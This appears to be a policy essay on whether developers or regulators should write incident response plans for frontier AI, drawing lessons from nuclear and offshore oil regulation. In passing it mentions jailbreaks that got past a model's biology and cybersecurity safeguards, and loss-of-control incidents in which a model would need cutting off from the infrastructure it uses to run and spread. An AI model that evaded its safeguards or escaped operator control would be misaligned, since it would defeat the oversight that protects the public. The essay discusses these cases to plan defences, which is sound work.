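# Who Should Write Incident Response Plans for Advanced AI: Developers or Regulators?

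## What is an incident response plan, and which parts can a regulator set?

An incident response plan sets out in advance how an organisation will detect, contain, report and recover from a harmful event. For advanced AI, these events are the theft of a model, its large-scale misuse, and model behaviour that operators can no longer control. The few companies that would need such plans are frontier developers, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a brief from the industry's own association, places the association's six members at the frontier: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. That list leaves out xAI and every Chinese developer.

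Whether developers or regulators should write these plans depends a good deal on what a plan contains, which depends on what a developer can do once something has gone wrong.

### What a developer can do

Most frontier models run on computers that the developer owns or rents. Customers reach them through a website, an app or an API, which lets other companies' software send requests to the model. The developer therefore keeps considerable control after release. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) lists the options. A developer can block particular users, restrict access to approved customers, or cap the number of requests per hour. It can also filter out one kind of output, such as the genetic sequences of viruses, or stop the model from browsing the web and operating other software. Its most drastic options are to withdraw the model from the market, cut the power to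 the machines that run it, or destroy the model.

Returning to an older model is an option between filtering requests and shutting a model down. When the filters on Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, block a request, it goes to an earlier, less capable model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

Isolation matters most when the model itself causes the incident. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) defines containment in such cases as the steps that stop the incident, mainly by cutting the system off from the infrastructure it needs to run and spread. The system can still exist, as long as it cannot operate freely. Finally, a developer can warn government agencies, customers who must switch to a fallback, and rival developers whose models may have the same weakness.

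Almost none of this works once the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, are outside the developer's control. Anyone with a copy can run the model on their own machines without the developer's filters. O'Brien and colleagues left openly released models out of their framework because restrictions on those models are largely unenforceable. The same problem arises when a closed model's weights are stolen. In either case, a plan can offer warnings and help to likely victims, but the developer can't recall the weights.

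A developer that is able to stop a model may also be unwilling to do so. O'Brien and colleagues pointed out that Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta pulled its science model Galactica after three days, both before customers had built much on them. They worried that companies would hesitate to pull models that many other products relied on, since a shutdown would break those products and send customers to competitors. This is one reason a regulator might want a say in the plan.

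### Response, reporting and sharing

The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes incident response from incident reporting and information sharing, although people often use "incident response" for anything a company does or says after an incident. Incident response is the work of containing, mitigating and recovering from an incident in real time, done mostly by the developer's own technical, legal and security staff. Incident reporting is a formal, one-way notice to a public authority after an event that meets a defined threshold, and the law usually requires it. Information sharing is a continuous and mostly voluntary exchange among companies, researchers and governments, so that they can learn from one another before the next incident.

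Suppose a developer finds a hole in its safeguards. Response is closing the hole, reporting is notifying the government, and sharing is describing the hole to a competitor so that the competitor can check its own model.

The distinction between responding and reporting matters for who writes the plan because a law can require companies to report incidents, but, as the Forum points out, a duty to report does not automatically create the capacity to respond. The Forum's members are the companies that would have to report, so its warnings against broad definitions of a reportable incident deserve somewhat less weight. Its point about capacity still holds, because a regulator could receive a timely and accurate report of an incident that nobody at the company knew how to stop.

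Capacity has to come from preparation, which people in the field seem to consider cost-effective. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore et al., 2026) drew on more than 20 industry leaders, officials and other experts. They ranked incident response frameworks and playbooks third among the most cost-effective things to work on in AI security, but not among the ten most important.

### The seven parts of a plan

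A plan can be broken into seven parts. A regulator could write any of them, and so could a developer.

| Part | Content | What a regulator could set | What a developer could set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Postulated events | Events that the plan assumes will happen | A list that every developer must cover, such as theft of weights | Further events peculiar to its own products |
| Objectives | Results that the response must achieve | A maximum time to containment | A stricter internal target |
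| Triggers | The evidence that starts the response | A common severity threshold | Alarm levels in its own monitoring |
| Actions | The steps that staff or software will take | Suspension of a service | The choice of accounts, features and model versions to restrict |
| Roles | The people who decide and the people who act | An officer with authority to stop a model at any hour | The person, the deputies and the on-call team |
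| Notifications | Who must hear of the incident, when, and in what detail | Deadlines for notice to authorities | Notices to customers and other developers |
| Exercises | Rehearsals of the plan | Their frequency, and the presence of outside observers | The details of each drill |

The question in the title is therefore seven questions, which may have different answers. A regulator has an obvious interest in the deadline for notices it receives, but it has much less to contribute to choosing which engineer is on call at night.

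A developer and a regulator can also share the work on any part. The regulator may prescribe headings for the developer to fill in, approve a draft the developer writes, or set a minimum that the developer is free to exceed. These arrangements divide the work differently. Approval, for instance, leaves the drafting to the developer but requires officials who can tell a good plan from a bad one.

The parts of a plan also depend on one another. An objective such as "contain the incident within a day" means little until someone defines which incidents it covers. If a regulator names the incidents but sets no objectives, each company can decide how well its response must work. A trigger is useless if the person who sees it overnight has no authority to act.

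### Three kinds of rule

*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) classifies rules by whether they target a firm's planning, its actions, or the effects of those actions on other people. Rules about actions require particular equipment or steps. Coglianese and Lazer call these technology-based, though the more common word is prescriptive. Performance-based rules target effects. They set a required result, such as a ceiling on workers' exposure to a chemical, and let the firm decide how to achieve it. Management-based rules target planning by requiring the firm to study its own hazards and write procedures to deal with them.

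The food safety rules that the US Department of Agriculture issued in 1996 are an example of management-based regulation. Meat and poultry processors had to review each stage of production and identify the points where they could eliminate or reduce a hazard. For each point, they set a limit, chose how to check it, and decided what to do if a reading went over. Inspectors could examine the plan and the records, but the firm did not need approval before it started. Some management-based rules are less binding. A Massachusetts law required firms to plan how to reduce their use of toxic chemicals, but did not require them to carry out the plans.

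The usual labels for types of rule can mislead. *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design*, a chapter of a 2018 report on high-hazard industries by the National Academies, the US scientific advisory body, notes that some professionals use "performance-based" for rules that really require management programmes. It also notes that "prescriptive" tends to carry disapproval, although an order to run a safety management programme prescribes a good deal. The chapter instead classifies rules by whether they command means or ends, and by whether they address one link in the chain that leads to an accident or the whole problem at once.

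Prescriptive rules require a means for one link, such as installing a particular type of valve. Performance-based rules require an end for one link, such as showing that everyone can leave the building within a set time. Management-based rules require a means for the whole problem, namely analysis and planning. General safety duties and liability after the fact set an end for the whole problem and leave the method entirely to the firm. According to the chapter, penalties after the event may be unacceptable as the only control where the harm could be catastrophic.

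Under this scheme, a duty to have an incident response plan is a management-based rule. A regulator can include other kinds of rule within that duty. A time limit for containment is performance-based, and an order to suspend a service is prescriptive. Naming the event is harder to classify. Under the food rules, the firm looks for the hazards itself, whereas a regulator who names the event does part of that analysis but leaves the response open.

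Such mixtures are normal. The National Academies found that rules requiring management systems tend to operate alongside rules aimed at specific sources of risk. For frontier AI, *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) argues that the right level of detail can vary between requirements and change over time, which is a good reason to consider the seven parts separately.

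### One event, four requirements

In a hypothetical case, a developer's model answers biology questions for students, doctors and drug researchers, with safeguards meant to stop it from helping anyone make a biological weapon. An outside researcher reports a new way past those safeguards. The company's staff confirm that it works but do not know who else has found it. A regulator could have written the requirement for responding to this situation in at least four ways. The wording and numbers in these examples are invented.

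The first version leaves every decision to the developer.

> The developer shall maintain an incident response plan and follow it.

Anthropic once imposed something close to this on itself. A policy it has since replaced listed severe jailbreaks (ways of prompting a model past its safeguards) among the incidents the company would prepare for. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) credited the policy for covering incidents at all, but objected that it promised future procedures instead of describing existing ones and was vague about what staff would do. An inspector applying this version could confirm that a plan exists and perhaps that people followed it, but the company would still judge whether the plan was any good. However, the company knows which filter failed and how quickly its engineers can change it, which a regulator is unlikely to know in advance.

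A regulator that wants a say in the result, but not in the method, could set an objective.

> Within 24 hours of confirming a bypass, the developer shall ensure that it no longer yields weapons-related help on any service the developer controls.

The company may now retrain the filter, send biology questions to an older model or suspend accounts, whichever works. The words "no longer" are difficult to apply, because a repair may not stop every attempt. When Anthropic repaired a gap in Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards in June 2026, its new filter blocked the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, by Anthropic's own account. Somebody has to decide whether that rate is enough, which requests to test and who runs the test. The draft would also let a company meet the deadline by refusing every question about biology, so an objective of this kind probably needs a second one that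 limits the loss to legitimate users.

Alternatively the regulator could fix the scenario and leave the objectives and the actions open.

> The developer shall plan for the following event and rehearse it each year. On a Saturday, a method of bypassing the model's safeguards appears on a public website. It usually works on dangerous biology requests. Some accounts have already been using it for ten days, and a lasting repair will take a week.

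In this version, the developer cannot assume that whoever discovers the problem is friendly or that the fix will be quick. With no fix for a week, it has to choose between disabling the model's biology answers and shutting down the model. Officials can also compare several companies' responses to the same event. But each company still decides what counts as a sufficient response, and one may decide that turning away new customers for a week is enough.

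In the last version the regulator chooses the actions.

> Within one hour of confirming a bypass, the developer shall block all biology requests from all users, preserve its records and notify the regulator.

An inspector can check compliance with a clock and a log, but the draft's mandatory action would harm users. Punto Informatico's *Fable 5* describes how the model started out with safeguards that stopped almost all biology questions, including harmless ones about symptoms and laboratory results. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Anthropic had cut the blocks by about 85 per cent while still barring work such as virology and toxicology. The mandatory action would again keep users from getting answers to harmless questions. That may be acceptable for a day but hard to defend for a month, and the draft doesn't say when the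 block ends.

A regulator can also require an action that the developer lacks the technical means to carry out. On 12 June 2026 the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and on Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards, after learning that Amazon researchers had found the gap in Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. The controls required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using the models. Anthropic says it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. General access to Fable 5 returned on 1 July. Although this was an emergency order rather than a rule about plans, officials had chosen the action, and the company's inability to check nationality turned a partial restriction into a complete one. A rehearsal might have exposed the problem beforehand.

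Two of the four drafts start the clock when the developer "confirms" a bypass, and neither defines the word. Anthropic complained after the June episode that governments have no agreed standard for when to act on a jailbreak. It has since published a draft five-level severity scale, for cybersecurity only. The scale rates a jailbreak by how much it adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many kinds of attack it assists, how easily someone can turn it into a working attack, and how easily others could find it. In one example, a jailbreak that led a model to discover the software flaw Log4Shell would have counted as serious in December 2021 but scores zero today, because every scanner already detects the flaw.

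If a regulator defined its trigger by the model's output alone, the definition would therefore go out of date. If the trigger depends on what other tools can do, someone has to keep comparing the model with those tools. If the developer does this, the developer also decides when the regulator's objectives and actions apply.

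## How do nuclear regulators and plant operators share the work of planning?

Nuclear regulators have for decades named the events that companies must prepare for. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses and inspects nuclear plants. The companies that hold the licences design the plants, write the procedures and staff the control rooms. The NRC and the companies divide the planning differently for accidents, evacuations and armed attacks.

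### Accidents inside and outside the design basis

A company that wants to build a reactor has to show by calculation that the plant would withstand a list of postulated events. NRC reviewers work from a standard guide that groups these events by what goes wrong, such as a pump stopping, a control rod moving when it shouldn't, or a pipe breaking. Reviewers also sort the events by frequency. Some, such as losing power from the grid, will probably happen at least once in a plant's life, and the reactor has to come through them with its fuel undamaged. Design basis accidents are rare enough that nobody expects one at any given plant, but the safety systems must still keep the public's radiation dose within a limit.

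For a water-cooled reactor, the best-known design basis accident is a clean break in the largest pipe carrying cooling water. US rules require the applicant to analyze this break, assume that a safety component fails at the same time, and show that the metal tubes around the fuel would stay below 2,200°F (about 1,200°C). So the regulator sets the event and the objective, while the company decides how to meet that objective, including which pumps, tanks and valves to use.

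Earthquakes and floods need a different approach because the hazards vary by site. US design criteria require the applicant to start from the worst events in the area's historical record and add a margin for the gaps in that record. For floods, the applicant does the first analysis and proposes a flood height, which NRC staff then review.

Accidents beyond the design basis usually involve several failures at once or a natural event larger than the one assumed. Engineers judged them too unlikely to design for, but that judgement can change. Early plants did not have to withstand the loss of both grid power and their own diesel generators. Risk studies then showed that this combination accounted for much of the danger of a core melting, and in 1988 the NRC required each plant to be able to cope with it for a set number of hours. The list of postulated events therefore depends partly on what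 people had thought of and taken seriously when the list was drawn up.

### Plans for the people outside

Emergency planning assumes that the design may fail anyway. The NRC tightened its requirements in *Emergency Planning* (1980), issued the year after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. The current version, 10 CFR 50.47 (eCFR, *Emergency plans*), bars the NRC from issuing a reactor's first operating licence without "reasonable assurance" that people can and will take adequate protective measures in a radiological emergency.

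The rule contains 16 planning standards, most of which fit the parts of a plan set out in the previous section.

| Part of the plan | What the standards require | What remains to be decided locally |
|---|---|---|
| Triggers | A standard scheme of emergency classes, based partly on plant instruments and measured releases (standard 4) | The readings that count at a particular plant |
| Actions | A range of protective measures, radiation limits for emergency workers, medical care and plans for recovery (10 to 13) | Whether to evacuate or shelter people in a given emergency |
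| Roles | Assigned responsibilities, adequate staff at all times, outside help, training and upkeep of the plan (1 to 3, 15, 16) | Names, numbers and organisation |
| Notifications | Procedures for alerting officials, responders and the public, with the content of messages settled beforehand (5 to 7) | Wording and equipment |
| Exercises | Periodic exercises and drills, and correction of the faults they expose (14) | The detailed scenario |

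The remaining two standards, 8 and 9, cover emergency facilities and the equipment for measuring radiation. None of the 16 names a particular accident.

NRC rules also require operators to be able to declare an emergency within 15 minutes of receiving the signs of one, and to notify state and local authorities within 15 minutes after that. Each site must hold an exercise every two years. The operator writes the scenario and sends it to the NRC in advance, and the scenarios must vary enough that staff can't just learn the expected answers.

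The operator writes only the plan for its own site. State and local governments plan for the surrounding area, because they control the roads, shelters and police. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) assesses their plans, the NRC assesses the operator's, and the NRC then makes the overall finding. State and local officials can order an evacuation, but their plans must have them rely on information from the plant, such as how severe the accident is, when they decide on the minimum first response.

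This arrangement also gave local governments some power over the plant. In the 1980s Suffolk County, on Long Island, refused to take part in planning for the new Shoreham reactor because it believed that residents could not evacuate safely. The NRC changed its rule in 1987 to let a utility submit its own plan when governments would not cooperate, and to presume that officials would generally follow that plan in a real emergency. Shoreham eventually got its licence but never operated commercially, because the utility had agreed with New York State to close it.

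Regulators set two planning zones, with distances that almost every large plant could use. Within about 10 miles of the plant, planners prepare to protect people from the radioactive plume by evacuation, sheltering and, as a supplement, potassium iodide tablets. Within about 50 miles, they concentrate on keeping contamination out of food and water. According to the Nuclear Energy Institute's *Emergency Preparedness at Nuclear Plants*, an industry account, the distances come from a joint study by the NRC and the Environmental Protection Agency, which found that the most significant effects of an accident would fall within about 10 miles. The study considered a range of accidents, including core melts.

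Whether 10 miles is enough remains disputed. During the Fukushima disaster in 2011, the US government urged Americans within 50 miles of the plant to leave. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2019), a group critical of the NRC, saw a disconnect between that advice and the planning rules. The NRC has a partial answer in FEMA's definition, in the eCFR, which describes a zone as an area that helps planners develop "a significant response base". Officials could extend that base in a worse accident. This answer is reasonable if they have practised doing so, because otherwise the base does little for a family 30 miles away.

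### A smaller zone for a smaller reactor

A ten-mile emergency planning zone makes less sense for a reactor a tenth of the usual size. In *Emergency Preparedness for Small Modular Reactors and Other New Technologies* (2023), the NRC created alternative emergency planning rules for small reactors and for those that use coolants such as gas, molten salt or liquid metal. It argued that accidents in these designs may develop more slowly and release less radioactive material. The alternative rules are optional and exclude water-cooled reactors licensed to produce more than 1,000 megawatts of heat.

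The new rule, 10 CFR 50.160 (eCFR, *Emergency preparedness for small modular reactors, non-light-water reactors*), requires the operator to show in drills and exercises that its staff can classify an event, repair malfunctions, protect workers, recommend protective measures to outside authorities and measure any release. The operator must list all its performance objectives by the start of each quarter and keep eight quarters of records on those objectives and how it measured them.

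The NRC calls this framework performance-based, but part of it is management-based, since the operator drafts the detailed objectives. The regulator still controls the list of functions and judges whether the demonstrations are good enough.

Under a companion provision, 10 CFR 50.33(g)(2), the plume zone covers the area where a member of the public could receive more than 10 millisieverts (1 rem) over 96 hours, and where prompt measures planned in advance are necessary. Ten millisieverts is roughly what an American receives from natural background radiation in three years. The dose calculation accounts for how likely the accidents are, how much radioactive material escapes and when, and the weather.

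If the resulting zone ends at the site boundary, the usual federal requirements for an offsite radiological plan do not apply, and FEMA does not review one. The operator must still plan to keep contaminated food and water from reaching people. Letting the operator calculate the zone makes good use of its knowledge of its own design and avoids preparing towns for a danger that may not reach them. But the zone's size then depends heavily on which accidents the company chooses to analyze. Leaving out one severe but unlikely sequence could shrink the zone, so NRC reviewers need to check the inputs to the calculation as well as the result.

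### An attacker the regulator describes

For deliberate attacks, the regulator specifies much more of the event. The design basis threat in 10 CFR 73.1 describes the attackers a plant must defend against. The public text assumes they are well trained, are willing to kill or be killed, carry automatic weapons and explosives, and know which equipment to destroy. They may come in several groups through several entrances, have help from an employee, and use vehicle bombs or a cyberattack. A second version of the threat covers the theft of material that could go into a nuclear weapon.

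The public text omits the number of attackers and the size of the bomb. The NRC shares those figures with operators in restricted documents, because a real attacker could use them to judge how much force to bring. The operator designs the fences, cameras, guard posts and response to meet a stated objective of preventing significant damage to the reactor core and sabotage of the spent fuel. The NRC also prescribes some of the security measures, including a minimum of ten armed responders. It tests these defenses with mock attacks, though the American Nuclear Society's *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026) reports that the plants will run these attacks themselves after 2028, with the NRC observing.

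A standard attacker is useful because every company has to defend against the same minimum, and none can save money by assuming a weaker enemy. But a great deal then depends on how officials choose the attacker.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined that choice in March 2006. The NRC had revised the threat in 2003, after the attacks of September 2001. The GAO found the process generally logical and well defined. NRC threat specialists had studied what terrorists had shown they could do and recommended changes to the assumed attacker. The same specialists then collected the nuclear industry's comments on their draft. The industry objected to some of the proposed weapons, and the later version omitted some of these.

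NRC officials replied that the changes came from further analysis of intelligence. The GAO did not disprove this, but it concluded that the process made it look as if the NRC had settled on what companies found reasonable and affordable to defend against. It recommended that a different office handle the industry's comments. The commissioners also had no explicit criteria for deciding what a private guard force could reasonably be expected to defeat, and the GAO recommended that they have some.

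The second recommendation seems to me the more important, except that a better process would not remove the judgement it concerns.

Private guards cannot fight off an army, and US rules do not require operators to defend against enemies of the United States. In 2007 the NRC also declined to add a deliberate crash by a large aircraft to the design basis threat, leaving other parts of government mainly responsible for preventing such attacks. The design basis threat therefore divides responsibility for defense between the company and the state. Anyone specifying which attackers AI developers must defend against would also have to decide where the developer's responsibility ends.

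### The wave at Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 a magnitude 9 earthquake struck off the north-east coast of Japan. Three reactors were running at Fukushima Daiichi, a plant owned by the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO). They shut down as designed, and diesel generators replaced the lost grid power. Less than an hour later a tsunami flooded most of the generators and much of the electrical equipment. The operators could not keep the reactors cool, and three cores melted.

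TEPCO originally designed the plant for a tsunami of 3.1 metres, based on the waves that reached Japan after the 1960 Chilean earthquake. The company raised the figure to 5.7 metres in 2002 and to about 6 metres in 2009. The main reactor buildings stood on ground 10 metres above sea level.

TEPCO had a much higher estimate by then. A government panel had concluded in 2002 that a large tsunami-producing earthquake could occur anywhere along the Japan Trench, including off Fukushima. In 2008 TEPCO applied that conclusion to its site and estimated a tsunami height of up to 15.7 metres. Managers doubted the assumption behind the estimate and asked for a study by Japan's society of civil engineers, but did not build new defences in the meantime. TEPCO gave the regulator the estimate on 7 March 2011. The tsunami four days later reached about 14 to 15 metres around the main buildings.

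The independent commission appointed by Japan's parliament reported in 2012 that the Fukushima disaster was man-made. It blamed both TEPCO and the regulators, who knew the plant needed better protection but let the company put it off. It also found that regulators had told operators not to worry about a long loss of all power, then asked them to help write the justification. A separate government-appointed committee criticised both sides for failing to prepare for a severe accident caused by a tsunami and for being overconfident about the safety of Japanese plants.

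Japanese courts have been more cautious about what TEPCO's leaders should have known. They acquitted former executives of criminal negligence, and the Supreme Court let the acquittals stand in March 2025, on the ground that the executives could not have foreseen a tsunami of that size. The acquittals show how easily an operator can call an alarming estimate too speculative to act on, but they don't show that TEPCO's planning was adequate, because a criminal conviction requires more certainty than a decision to move some generators to higher ground.

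Another company, Tohoku Electric, had a plant at Onagawa that came through the same tsunami, even though it was closer to the earthquake. The wave there reached about 13 metres, but the company had built on ground nearly 15 metres above sea level after its engineers studied older tsunamis. Both companies answered to the same national regulator. An operator with good judgement can do better than the official minimum, but the regulator cannot count on every operator having good judgement.

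Fukushima is therefore weak evidence for simply letting a regulator choose which events to plan for. Japan's regulator relied heavily on the operator's analysis and did not insist on seeing or acting on the worst estimate. A regulator that sets postulated events needs its own experts and a right to see companies' internal estimates when they are made, including the ones that managers reject.

### Preparing for a loss of power, whatever the cause

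After Fukushima, the NRC tried to make plants' emergency planning depend less on predicting the right event. In March 2012 it ordered every US plant to prepare for an external disaster that knocks out all alternating-current power and normal access to cooling water. The plant must be able to maintain the same functions whether the cause is an earthquake, a flood or something nobody had considered: cooling the reactor core and the spent fuel, and keeping the containment building intact.

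The Nuclear Energy Institute wrote the industry's guide to meeting the order, known as FLEX, and the NRC endorsed it with some clarifications. The response has three phases:

1. Operators first use equipment already installed in the plant, such as batteries and steam-driven pumps.
2. They then connect portable pumps and generators stored on the site.
3. Further equipment arrives from outside, including from two shared depots near Memphis and Phoenix that can reach any US plant within about 24 hours.

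The regulator set the objectives here, and the companies worked out the actions together. Sharing the depots saved each company from buying everything itself, and common equipment made it easier for one plant to help another. The United States had taken a similar approach after 2001, when the NRC required plants to prepare for large fires and explosions. The Japanese parliamentary commission thought the Fukushima accident might have been preventable if Japan's regulator had passed on those measures and TEPCO had adopted them.

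FLEX still relies partly on postulated events. A portable pump is useless if floodwater reaches its storage shed, so someone must choose the flood height the shed has to withstand. US plants recalculated their flood and earthquake hazards after Fukushima, and NRC staff proposed a permanent rule requiring the emergency equipment to withstand the recalculated hazards. In January 2019 the commissioners voted three to two to remove that general requirement, leaving the matter to plant-by-plant reviews.

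For an AI developer, the comparable functions would be stopping a model, cutting off its access to other systems and keeping essential services running without it. The developer could rehearse all three without knowing whether a thief, a customer or the model itself had caused the incident.

### The revisions of 2025 and 2026

The US rules are changing. In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which directed the NRC to revise its regulations wholesale. According to the NRC's *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300*, the order gave the agency 18 months, until November 2026, to issue final rules. The two most relevant proposals will probably miss that deadline. As of 1 September, the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) listed 12 January 2027 for the final security rule and 26 February 2027 for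 the final rule on reactor licensing and emergency planning.

The licensing proposal would extend the 2023 approach to every type of reactor. An NRC (2026) announcement describes performance-based emergency planning, with zones tailored to each plant's design. Large plants could seek an alternative to the standard 10-mile zone. Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp* (2026) reports that public comments on the proposal closed on 31 August.

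The same proposal, NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, would change how the NRC and companies choose postulated events. It would add definitions of "design basis event" and "beyond design basis event" to the regulations, and draft guidance would set data-based thresholds for sorting events into the two categories. The proposal would also drop the requirement to evaluate accidents in which a control rod drops or shoots out of the core, which can cause a sudden rise in power. Applicants could instead propose a different design basis accident for the systems that control the nuclear reaction.

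There is a sensible case for this, since an event written for one kind of reactor may have little relevance to another, and a company shouldn't have to analyse an accident that its design makes impossible. Clear thresholds could also make decisions more consistent. But the executive order calls for the NRC to concentrate on "credible, realistic risks", and TEPCO's managers did not consider a 15.7-metre wave credible enough to build for. Data-based thresholds work less well for rare events with a short historical record than for frequent failures.

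The NRC's (2026) security proposal, published in June, would replace several prescriptive requirements with performance-based ones. The agency estimates net savings of $561 million to $1.01 billion over 30 years, depending on how it discounts future costs, with nearly all of that going to the industry. NRC Chairman Ho Nieh said in the agency's announcement that the rule would remove unnecessary burdens "without compromising security". In *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026), the Union of Concerned Scientists objected that owners could "dramatically weaken" their defences. The savings estimate doesn't resolve this disagreement, because removing a requirement can save money whether or not it was useful.

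Giving operators more freedom makes the regulator's technical judgement more important, because inspectors can no longer rely on a list of required equipment. The NRC may have fewer staff with that judgement. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD data* reports unusually high staff losses and a White House budget plan to cut nearly 200 more full-time employees. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May 2026 that the agency had lost its "very senior, most experienced folks" and that interns and fellows would replace them.

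## What happened when oil, gas and chemical companies wrote their own plans?

Oil, gas and chemical companies have had more freedom than nuclear operators. They write their own response plans, and many also calculate how bad the worst accident could be. A regulator then accepts or approves the result, sometimes after very little checking.

### Piper Alpha and the safety case

On 6 July 1988, leaking gas exploded on Piper Alpha, an oil and gas platform that Occidental Petroleum operated in the UK North Sea. The explosion and fires killed 167 people. Workers on the day shift had removed a safety valve from a pump for maintenance, and the night shift started the pump without knowing this. The emergency plan relied on the platform's manager to order an evacuation, preferably by helicopter. Smoke kept the helicopters away, the manager never gave the order, and many of the dead had been waiting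 for it in the accommodation block. Two neighbouring platforms that shared pipelines with Piper Alpha were slow to stop production, which helped feed the fire.

A consultant had warned Occidental that a long fire fed by a gas pipeline could destroy the platform, but managers did not act because they considered such a fire too unlikely.

Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge, led the public inquiry, which published its report on 12 November 1990. The government immediately accepted all 106 of its recommendations (Barrell, 1992). Until then the Department of Energy had overseen offshore safety, mostly through prescriptive rules and sample inspections. Its inspectors had visited Piper Alpha in June 1987 and again in June 1988, the month before the explosion. Cullen judged those visits "superficial to the point of being little use as a test of safety" because they had missed faults that were easy to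 find (Oil & Gas Journal, 1990). He partly blamed persistent understaffing and inadequate guidance for inspectors.

Cullen's main remedy was the safety case, an idea that some AI developers have since taken up. Each platform's operator must identify the hazards that could cause a major accident and show that its controls, including evacuation arrangements, are adequate. It must also provide a temporary refuge where people can survive for a stated time. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which took over from the Department of Energy, assesses the safety case. Operating without an accepted one is an offence, according to HSE. Mansfield (1992) described the new rules as goal-setting, because operators had to show that their safety measures suited the purpose.

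Operators submitted 214 of 215 safety cases on time, and the other arrived from Norway a day late, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *U.K. Pressing Campaign to Improve Offshore Safety*. But putting the regime fully into practice took until November 1995, Baily (1996) reports in *Offshore Northern Europe U.K. Offshore Safety Regime Raises New Challenges*.

The effect of the change is harder to judge. No fire or explosion on a UK platform has since killed nearly as many people. But such disasters were rare before 1988 too, and the safety case was only one of several changes. In 1989, for instance, the government required emergency shut-off valves on pipelines connected to platforms. This prescriptive rule directly addressed one of the reasons the Piper Alpha fire was so bad.

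Much of the other evidence is opinion. For a review of the 2015 version of the rules, HSE surveyed and interviewed companies, workers' safety representatives and its own inspectors. Most agreed that a safety case was the most effective way to control major hazards offshore. These respondents know the system well, but they also work within it, and the review did not compare accident rates under different systems. *Offshore Safety Management Systems*, an academic study, called the original regulations a major step in the right direction that still left gaps. In *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?*, the consultants Thompson and Taylor (2018) asked how to make safety cases more relevant.

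The evidence therefore suggests that the safety case was a reasonable replacement for rules and inspections that had failed. It does not show how much of the improvement came from operators doing their own analysis and how much came from a better regulator reading it.

### BP's plan for the Gulf of Mexico

On 20 April 2010 the Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out beneath the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon, in about 1,500 metres of water. Eleven workers died, and oil flowed from the seabed for 87 days.

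BP, which owned most of the well, had an approved spill response plan. After the Exxon Valdez tanker spill, Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, which required companies to plan for a worst-case discharge. For drilling, the federal regulator, the Minerals Management Service (MMS), defined this as the daily volume that could escape in an uncontrolled blowout. BP calculated that volume for its own operations.

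The company's regional plan contained three worst cases, the largest being 250,000 barrels a day, and its separate filing for the Macondo well gave a worst case of 162,000. The actual flow was much lower. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, cites an estimated total of 172.2 to 205.8 million gallons in its report on a different spill that summer, *Enbridge Incorporated Hazardous Liquid Pipeline Rupture and Release* (2012). Over 87 days, that averages 47,000 to 56,000 barrels a day.

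BP had planned for a flow several times larger than the actual one, and claimed in its plan that its contractors could recover nearly 500,000 barrels of oil a day from the water. By the government's estimate, skimming vessels collected only about 3 per cent of the oil that escaped, which means they recovered less in almost three months than BP had claimed was possible in a single day.

BP also had no equipment ready to close a damaged well at that depth. Engineers lowered a steel dome over the leak, then tried to force heavy mud down the well. Both attempts failed, and a new cap stopped the flow on 15 July. PEER, a campaign group for public employees, pointed out in its press release *Did Anyone Actually Read BP’s Oil Spill Response Plan?* that the plan contained no information on how to handle a deepwater blowout.

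PEER also found that BP's plan, dated 30 June 2009, listed sea lions, seals, sea otters and walruses among the Gulf's sensitive wildlife, though none of them lives there. The material came from government web pages about other regions. The plan also listed a scientist who had been dead for four years as a wildlife expert to call on. A congressional hearing in June 2010 revealed that four other oil companies had nearly identical plans, three of which also mentioned walruses.

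The mention of walruses in the plan did no damage in itself, but it shows that nobody who knew the Gulf had read those pages carefully, either at BP or at the MMS, which approved the plan.

President Obama appointed the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling to investigate. It concluded that the disaster was foreseeable and preventable, and that neither industry nor government was ready to contain a deepwater blowout, according to a summary by ARCUS, an Arctic research consortium. The commission blamed management failures at several companies, not only at BP. It also found that the MMS had failed to keep up with the industry's technology, and that its funding had stayed flat for two decades while deepwater drilling grew dramatically. The MMS also collected the government's revenue from the oil, which gave it another reason to be lenient.

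The government was also unprepared to measure the flow of oil, another task that the plan might have assigned. For several weeks officials put the flow at 5,000 barrels a day, about a tenth of later estimates. *The Amount and Fate of the Oil*, a staff working paper of the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, described how the underestimate contributed to a loss of public confidence in the response.

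After the spill, US regulators required companies drilling in deep water to show they had access to equipment for capping a well on the seabed. Several large oil companies then paid for a shared stock of it, much as US nuclear operators did with emergency pumps and generators after Fukushima.

### Seventeen hours at Marshall

On 25 July 2010, ten days after BP capped its well, a pipeline belonging to the Canadian company Enbridge ruptured in a wetland at Marshall, Michigan. It spilled about 843,000 gallons of crude oil, much of which flowed down a creek into the Kalamazoo River. About 320 people reported symptoms consistent with exposure to the oil. By the time the NTSB published its report two years later, the clean-up had cost more than $767 million.

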